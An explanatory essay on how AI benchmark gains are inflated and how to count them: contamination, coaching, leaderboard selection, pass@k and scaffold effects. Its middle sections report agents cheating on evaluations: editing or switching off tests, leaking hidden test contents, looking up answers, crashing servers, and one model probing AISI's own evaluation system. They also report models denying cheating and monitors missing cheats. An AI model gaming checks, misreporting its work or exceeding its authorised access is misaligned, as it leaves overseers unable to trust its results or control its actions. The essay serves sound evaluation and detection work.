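In AI, contamination is the equivalent of leaked questions, and training on a test's format resembles coaching. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviewed about 110 studies of benchmark flaws and found contamination and gamed results among the recurring complaints. Contamination is often accidental, because some web pages used for training contain benchmark questions with their solutions.

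*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily old questions can mislead researchers. The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. The usual method, in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones, raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards still raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.6.

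Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues think the cause was a limit on how far each update can change the model's probabilities. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, but one with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, but the limit restricts increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits. This model often reasoned by writing computer code, and its answers were more often correct when it did. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

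Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued instead that the model had been trained on the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time, and it correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the questions.

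Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that contamination explains the earlier result. The test isn't decisive, though, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

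Part of the gain also came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the original model did much worse when questions were put in a chat template, a standard wrapper it had not been trained on. Reinforcement learning largely restored the performance it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise studies that measure gains from such low starting scores, arguing that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model with ordinary prompting.

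Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (late 2025) reports that its training data are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test questions, not the training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a third explanation, that random rewards work on models that are already strong, and considers the question open. It also notes that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with a maths instruction, which suggests that the training can bring out an ability the model already has.

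Under either explanation, the 21.4-point gain from random rewards is not a real improvement in mathematical capability, because the model had either memorised the answers or learned to make better use of methods it already knew. The random-reward run therefore serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. It suggests that only about 8 of the 29.1 points gained from ordinary training depended on rewarding correct answers, although the two effects may overlap.

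### Training on the test task

Training a model on many questions like those in a benchmark can raise its score, even if it never sees the benchmark's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examined more than 50 open models on two popular benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions about academic subjects and one of school maths problems. Models released after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks and tested it again, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

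This design gives every model the same coaching, whereas an audit test would look for pupils who had received none. It shows that the newer models led because of their preparation, not because they had a better way to turn computation into general ability. It doesn't show that they couldn't do school maths. Training on hundreds of thousands of maths problems may well teach a model mathematics, which is fine for a user who wants maths problems solved. But the higher score isn't evidence of progress on tasks for which nobody had prepared the model.

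### Submitting the best of many variants

Developers can also raise a published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result, which produces an apparent gain even if all the versions are equally good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 rating points apart.

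The developer can easily remove this kind of luck by collecting new votes for the chosen variant and discarding the old ones. New votes don't help if the variant is good at little besides pleasing the website's voters. Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released later ranked 32nd. This was also a failure of continuity, since the system with the high score was not the one people could download.

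### Old benchmarks with new questions

Retests on new questions have often been more reassuring. The classic example is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019), which built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old photographs corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. The best models therefore did not seem to have adapted to the old photographs, despite years of competition on them.

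The new photographs were apparently a little harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop in scores to a statistical bias in how the researchers had matched new photographs to old ones. After correcting for it, they estimated the unexplained drop at about 4 points instead of 12. A lower score on a rebuilt test therefore isn't enough to show that the old score was inflated.

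Results for language models were more varied. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that imitate the widely used GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation.

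All these models are now old, and the test's design also limits what the results can show. Like the school district's parallel form, GSM1k has new questions in a familiar style. It can expose memorised answers, but a model that has practised thousands of similar word problems will do well on both the old and new questions. A good result on new questions therefore rules out memorisation, the crudest kind of inflation, but does not test for coaching.

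More recent coding benchmarks have had problems with both their questions and their graders. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software fixes on which scores had doubled in a year. It had examined 138 problems that its models often failed and found at least 59% of them had faulty tests that could reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the tasks from memory.

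These two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the instructions never mention, a capable programmer will fail it and a model that remembers the original fix will pass. Near the top of such a benchmark, another point may be better evidence of memory than of skill. That doesn't mean the earlier rise was false, since models had to solve many sound problems to reach 80%.

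OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When it appeared in 2025, the best models solved about 23% of its tasks, compared with over 70% on Verified. Its designers had chosen longer and harder tasks, so the difference can't be called inflation.

### When scores fall but the ranking stays the same

As with a change of grader, it is safest to compare gains, because harder questions affect the old and new models alike. In this invented example, all three models take an old benchmark and a fresh version of it:

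| Model | Old questions | Fresh questions | Gain over the earlier model, old questions | Gain over the earlier model, fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60% | 50% | – | – |
| New model X | 80% | 71% | 20 points | 21 points |
| New model Y | 82% | 60% | 22 points | 10 points |

Every score fell, but both new models still beat the earlier one. Model X kept its entire gain, so the 9-point fall in its score probably reflects harder questions. Model Y lost more than half of its gain, which comparing only the models' rankings would not have shown.

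An unchanged ranking among new models is even weaker evidence. If X and Y had memorised the same share of the old questions, their scores would fall by similar amounts and their order would stay the same, even though the old scores overstated the progress of both. Detecting this requires a comparison with a model that could not have prepared for the old questions, preferably one trained before they were published. Even then, the comparison is unreliable for scores close to 0% or 100%.

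## How should a gain be counted when the model cheats on the test?

New questions stop a model from reciting answers it memorised in training, but an agent that can run code and search the internet may still cheat by finding the answer online or tampering with the program that grades it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to this problem in late 2025. According to its opening page, *Background*, what matters for measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. If it does, the score is misleading, even if the model broke no written rule and had no reason to think the solution was unwelcome.

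*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model gets hold of the answer during the test, which can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating and had people confirm the successful cases. Some models looked up published solutions to hacking puzzles, or downloaded a later version of a program with the bug already fixed. Others switched off a failing check instead of repairing the fault, or crashed a server by flooding it with data when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

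Cheating succeeded in at least 4.8% of runs on the benchmark with the crashed servers, and in 0.3% or less on the two others with reported figures. Attempts were much more common. Even rare cheating can matter when scores are close. One model, o4-mini, passed 5 of 498 software tasks by cheating, which amounts to one percentage point. The effect can be much larger. NIST reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers, and that their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked the website hosting many of those benchmarks. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the rules.

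*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating differently, as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not it works. All five models in AISI's hacking tests tried this. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Counting attempts makes sense for deciding how far to trust a model, but only successful attempts inflate its score.

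Evaluators can't detect cheating just by asking the model. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.

### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easy to identify by using tests that no honest solution can pass. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the instructions. If the instructions ask for a function that doubles a number, for example, an altered test might require that doubling 2 gives 5. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions when the tests contradicted them, and not to edit the tests. An agent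 that passes must therefore have cheated, perhaps by editing the tests or by writing code that detects the test and returns the wrong answer it requires.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong expected answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI later found no clear link between capability and cheating, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more.

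Because the researchers knew that every pass was a cheat, they could also measure how well language models detect cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on the puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. An evaluator who relied on them on SWE-bench would have counted the other 35–58% as honest successes.

It is tempting to use the cheating rate to correct an ordinary benchmark score. Suppose a model can honestly solve a share h of the tasks and cheats successfully on a share c of the rest. Its score s is then

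s = h + (1 − h)c, so h = (s − c) / (1 − c).

If a model can solve half the tasks honestly and cheats on 40% of the others, it will score 70%. A predecessor with the same ability that never cheated would score 50%, so the 20-point gain would come entirely from cheating. Correcting a score for cheating requires an accurate estimate of how often the model cheats on tasks it can't solve. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one impossible version of a benchmark and 76% in another. If a model scored 80%, the first rate would imply that it solved 57% of the tasks honestly, and the second would imply 17%. This calculation assumes that the model tries each task honestly first, and that it cheats as often on tasks that are too hard for it as on impossible ones.

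### The same model under different instructions

Cheating rates depend heavily on what the evaluator tells the model. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the puzzles with contradictory tests. All four told the model not to modify the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with the loosest prompt, which also told it to pass every test, and on 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The same change cut the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable puzzles.

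Wording had less effect on the larger software tasks. With contradictory tests, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting models flag a faulty task for a human and stop lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the models also did worse on the solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks but stopped only some of the cheating.

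Test rules can also be too strict. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a hacking test whose instructions barred models from looking up any details of a flaw. Human security researchers would normally download the program's source code and study it, so the rule put models that obeyed it at an unrealistic disadvantage. Under the new instructions, models may do this but may not look up a ready-made attack, and they are told that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure. Any older model in the comparison then needs to be retested under the new rules.

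### Three ways to score a cheat

Once evaluators have found the cheats, they have to decide how to count them. Suppose a new model attempts ten tasks: it solves 3 honestly, fails 4 honestly and cheats on 3. Its predecessor solved 4 of the same tasks and never cheated, so its score is 40% however cheats are counted.

| How to count the cheats | New model's score | Change from the old model |
|---|---|---|
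| As failures | 3 of 10, or 30% | Down 10 points |
| As successes | 6 of 10, or 60% | Up 20 points |
| Discard them | 3 of 7, or 43% | Up 3 points |

Only one of the two models cheats, so whether evaluators find a gain depends on which rule they use to score cheating. Applying the same rule to both models can deal with a change of grader, but it doesn't solve this problem.

Counting cheats as failures can understate what a model can do honestly, because it may cheat on a task it could have solved. If the new model could have solved two of the three tasks it cheated on, its honest success rate would be 50%. Counting cheats as successes overstates its ability unless it could have solved all three.

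Discarding the cheated tasks assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. But models probably cheat more on tasks they find difficult. Zhong and colleagues found that average cheating rose from 33% to 38% when models could try again after failing. If so, discarding cheated tasks makes the test easier by removing hard ones. Those are often the most informative tasks for a strong model, since it will solve the easy ones anyway. If the new model could not have solved any of the three cheated tasks, its honest rate is 30%, and the 43% we get by discarding them is too high.

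Without more information, the evaluator knows only that the honest rate on these ten tasks is between 30% and 60%, and even 30% is too high if some of the "honest" successes were undetected cheats. When practical, it is better to close the loophole and run the three tasks again. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline for this reason. If some cheating still gets through, CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if they are rare and marking them as failures if they are common.

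Counting cheats as failures is right for a customer who wants to know how often an agent will do a job as instructed, because a cheated job still has to be done. It is less suited to estimating capability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a cheat is not evidence that the model can or can't do the task, because the output was not directed at the task. That is a reason to discard cheats, but the result then provides little evidence about the kinds of task the model cheated on.

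### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. METR counted the model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. By this definition, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

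| How METR counted the cheats | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The first figure would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The last figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

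METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They depended too much on which cheats METR had detected and how it treated them. The highest figure was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheats left no data for several informative long tasks. Even after METR (2026) expanded the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a skilled human eight hours or more.

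Estimates for the strongest models were already imprecise, even without cheating. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR can bracket a model's ability only if the model solves some tasks and fails others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

A modest number of cheats can have such a large effect because of how METR calculates a horizon. METR fits an S-curve to a model's results, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The fit assumes that each doubling of the human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human working time but otherwise followed the assumption closely.

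Take an invented model that honestly solves 80% of one-hour tasks. On ten 16-hour tasks, it has 5 honest successes, 3 honest failures and 2 cheats. An S-curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

| How to count the two cheats | Success rate at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 50% | 16 hours |
| Discard them | 62.5% | About 81 hours |
| As successes | 70% | About 1,250 hours |

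Two cheats in ten tasks multiply the horizon by almost 80. They flatten the curve so much that it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task, where there are no results to check it against.

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and did not believe the model could fully automate AI research and development.

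This was a reasonable conclusion, but the evidence for it is weaker than a direct measurement. A model that cheats on METR's tasks may also cheat on other benchmarks, but cheating would usually raise its scores, and they still didn't look extraordinary. The trend is less helpful, because we can't detect a model that has departed from the trend by assuming that new models are probably close to it.

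### Is finding an exploit a capability gain?

One could object that METR's standard method throws away evidence of real ability. Finding a hidden answer is difficult, and a weaker model might not manage it. In CAISI's logs, only o3 and GPT-5 solved the hacking puzzles by finding answers online, and they were among the newer and more capable models it examined. This skill may matter more than the one being tested to someone worried about AI systems escaping human control. AISI describes a hacking task that a setup error had made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation system by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert.

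The boundary between cheating and resourcefulness also depends on what the evaluator wants. Programmers look things up all the time, and an engineer who found an existing fix for a bug would be foolish to write it again. If a company wants its software repaired by any legitimate means, an agent that finds the existing fix has done the job.

On a benchmark of bug fixes, a model can look up the answer only because the designers used bugs that had already been fixed. A customer with a new bug has no such answer to find. Likewise, extracting the expected answer from a test environment doesn't help with work for which nobody has written an answer. A model that gets better at finding answers in these ways may be improving at finding exploits, but that doesn't make it better at writing software.

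Time horizons make the mismatch especially clear. Suppose a skilled human would need 20 hours to do a task as intended but only 30 minutes to find the exploit. A model that uses the exploit has shown that it can do a 30-minute hacking task. Counting this as a 20-hour success credits the model with work that the exploit lets both models and humans skip.

The number of cheats is also a poor measure of the ability to exploit systems, because it depends on how often a model tries. GPT-5 did not lose its hacking skills when a stricter prompt cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. To learn whether models have become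 better at finding exploits, evaluators should give them a separate test where that is the assigned task, especially if the models have found exploits in other tests.

### Harder tasks

By November 2026 METR had new, harder tasks with checkable answers, on which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026), METR kept 222 of its earlier tasks and added 36 harder ones in 12 groups, some of which call for judgment as well as working code. It also ran 75 tasks in which models had to reproduce existing programs.

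The longer tasks, some of which would take people hundreds of hours, make it possible to measure horizons that METR previously had to extrapolate. Evaluators still have to decide how to count a cheat, and an agent probably has more chances to find a shortcut in a longer task. The longer tasks also add a new source of error, because for 31 of the 36, METR had experts estimate the human working time instead of measuring it.

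The choice of how to score cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by a factor of at least 24, which is more than errors in human working times would change it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons under different assumptions about these times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but cheating can, because some models cheat much more than others.

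## Does it count when the gain comes from more attempts, more computation or better tools?

Even when every success is genuine, a score can rise because a developer lets the model try each task more times, gives it longer to reason, or provides better tools. The resulting system may well be more useful, but the model itself may be unchanged. To distinguish improvements in the model from the effects of these added resources, evaluators need to know how the success rate changes with the number of attempts, the reasoning time and the tools.

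### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its tasks.

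Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, can solve 80 of 100 tasks, each with probability 0.05. After reinforcement learning, it can solve only 60 of those tasks, but each with probability 0.8.

| Attempts per task | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 48% |
| 4 | 15% | 60% |
| 16 | 45% | 60% |
| 64 | 77% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is far ahead at first, but the base model overtakes it at 28 attempts. Someone who asks a question once and has to rely on the answer should prefer the trained model. Someone with an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, might prefer the base model, because the checker can pick out one correct answer among many wrong ones. Without a checker, a high pass@64 is of little use because the user can't tell which of the 64 answers is right.

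If a capability is something a system would reliably succeed at, either model could be considered better, depending on the system it is used in. The base model alone isn't reliable at any task here, but a system that gives it 64 attempts and a checker solves each of its 80 tasks 96% of the time. Training made the model better at giving single answers but less useful in that larger system. A claim of improvement therefore has to include the number of attempts.

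In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators run each task n times and count the c successes. Putting c/n into the formula gives estimates that are too low on average. A better method is to calculate what share of all possible sets of k runs contains at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With one success in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. The simpler method would give 44%.

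### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Curves like these are central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after training in which a program checked the answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

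Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some rare ones. As further evidence, they found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

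There is a simple reason why reinforcement learning might struggle to add abilities. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) The model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. With groups of eight, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time for a problem with p = 0.05, and 99% of the time for one with p = 0.001.

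Critics of the elicitation view, the idea that training only brings out abilities a model already has, have questioned whether pass@k measures reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It concludes that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning, and that this resolves some of the conflicting results.

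Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found the same crossing on programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The hand-checked samples were small, but guessing can't be the whole explanation.

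Another reply is that the training was too short. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. A small model got 29 maths problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. On the other side, when training resumed from an apparent plateau and ran for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Most of the early change had been in formatting, and improvements associated with reasoning built up more slowly. But the later gain is only in accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model could solve problems that had been out of reach.

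The result also depends on the model and the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that the pass@k curves for the trained and base models crossed on AIME at 7 billion parameters, but at 32 billion the trained model stayed ahead throughout. The paper warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings and recommends treating it as an informative but incomplete guide to what a model can solve.

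### How reliable steps become new abilities

The best argument that reinforcement learning creates abilities accepts that it only strengthens existing skills. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with several steps, all of which the model must get right. If the steps are independent, the probability of solving the problem is the product of the probabilities for each step. For five steps,

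0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024, while 0.7^5 ≈ 0.168.

A model that succeeds at each step of a five-step problem 30% of the time will almost never solve the whole problem. If its success rate on each step rises to 70%, it will solve the problem about once in six attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

To test this, the researchers invented four algebraic systems, including one modelled on the rotors of an Enigma machine, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single-step problems and tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps. They put a problem in the "null set" if the base model failed all 128 attempts, and in the "feasible set" if a model solved it at least one time in eight. Training moved 22.6% of the null problems into the feasible set, where the average success rate was about 60%. However, the Llama and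 Gemma models got worse at some single steps they had already mastered, while Qwen mostly did not.

This is good evidence that training on parts can make a model able to solve the whole. Whether to call the result a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Evaluators who allowed 1,024 attempts would probably find that the base model could already solve the problem, and would say that the same training made it more reliable.

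The distinction between greater reliability and a new capability matters less as tasks get longer. On a task with 20 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about one time in eight. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time would need about 29 billion attempts on average to succeed once. The second model can technically do the task, but too rarely for anyone to use that ability, so for long tasks it seems reasonable to count a large enough gain in reliability as a new capability.

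Cai and colleagues found another way past the limit. Across five models and three maths benchmarks, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then tried three rounds of training. In each round, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher model's solutions to about 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models' average. Some of the gain came from the teacher, so this result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

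The evidence so far suggests that short reinforcement learning on standard maths and coding problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, though models sometimes stop solving problems they had solved only rarely. Training with multi-step tasks or outside guidance can help models solve new problems, and longer training or larger models may do so too. But these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs of leading developers.

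### When the scaffold improves

The same question arises when the weights stay fixed and the scaffold changes. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, had a coding agent rewrite the scaffolds of several open models, then compared the old and new versions over many attempts. On LawBench, where the task is to predict the criminal charges in a legal case, a 20-billion-parameter model with its new scaffold beat a 120-billion-parameter model with the original scaffold by 16 points at pass@1. The larger model took the lead at 11 attempts, and at 64 it led 60% to 56%.

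The small model scored 25 points higher at pass@1 with the new scaffold than with the old one, but only 3 points higher at pass@64. With the old scaffold, it solved 53 of the 100 test cases at least once. With the new one, it solved 49 of those 53 and 7 others at least once. About 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1 came from solving those 49 cases more often.

Some scaffold changes did more than this. One question in HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold repeated the original question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 runs. The new scaffold searched for the name it had just discovered, found the page in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. More attempts would probably not have helped the old system. But the model had not changed, so in Harding and Sharadin's sense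 it could already answer the question under some conditions, which the new scaffold supplied.

The new scaffolds helped less with hard questions. On the hard HotpotQA questions, replacing the scaffold from the original search with one optimised for those questions raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3% but left pass@128 at 73.2%. A model four times as large reached 78.0% with the old scaffold.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) also found that the model running an agent matters more than the model improving its scaffold (or "harness"). On SWE-bench Verified, using different models to rewrite an agent's scaffold changed its score by at most 5.0 points, while the gap between the strongest and weakest agents was 53.5 points.

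### Scores at equal cost

Every score depends on the budget used to get it, even if nobody reports that budget. Suppose a new agent scores 60% and its predecessor 50%, but the new one uses ten times as much computation. If the old agent would score 62% with the same budget, the new design is worse at that budget. Evaluators can check for this by plotting each system's score against its computation or cost. A system whose curve is higher everywhere is better at any budget in the range tested, but if the curves cross, the better choice depends on the user's budget.

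A leaderboard that lists only scores can leave out very large differences in cost. On *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview scored 48.8% when given worked examples, and GPT-5.5 scored 49.4% without them. The DeepSeek agent cost about 1/28 as much.

Equal budgets are especially important for agents that revise their own scaffolds, because each revision involves more attempts at the tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared this approach with simpler ways of using five attempts per task. They tested three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In one setting, the agents had no access to the tests that graded their work. In the other, they could use the test results as feedback, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. These are the averages:

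| How the agent used its attempts | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revising its answer four times | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Revising one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising the scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When test results are available, revising a shared scaffold appears to gain 11 points over a single attempt. But simply trying five times gains 14, so the extra attempts are enough to explain the improvement. The researchers matched the number of attempts but not the total computation. Rewriting a scaffold also takes computation, so matching the total would probably have favoured the simpler methods even more.

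A better scaffold could still be worth having if it helped with new tasks, because a developer pays for the search once but pays for repeated attempts on every task. If the search costs $2,000 and each later attempt costs $1, a scaffold that does as well in one attempt as the old one does in five saves $4 per task and pays for itself after 500 tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether evolved scaffolds help with new tasks by evolving them on 45 tasks, choosing among them on 10 others and scoring them on the remaining 34. The original scaffold and the evolved ones both averaged 63.2%.

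The advantage remained on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to discover. With 2,000 actions in each case, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 by repeatedly refining its play and 77.5 when it could also revise its scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compared successive frames of a game. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that revising the scaffold helps less on Terminal-Bench because a basic prompt and a command line are enough for most of the tasks that models can solve. Because the agents adapted their scaffolds to each ARC-AGI-3 game, the gain shows that they adapted well, not that they found a better scaffold for games in general.

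*EvoMAS* (2026), a method that evolves teams of agents, also kept its lead over simpler methods that used at least as many tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 42.7% of tasks using 29 million tokens. Choosing the best of ten ordinary runs solved 37.8% using 40 million. Running an ordinary agent in a loop until it had used 29 million solved 33.6%, no more than a single run using 2.3 million. Extra computation helps only if the system has a good way to use it, so an evaluator should give the old system both more computation and the best simple method available for using it.

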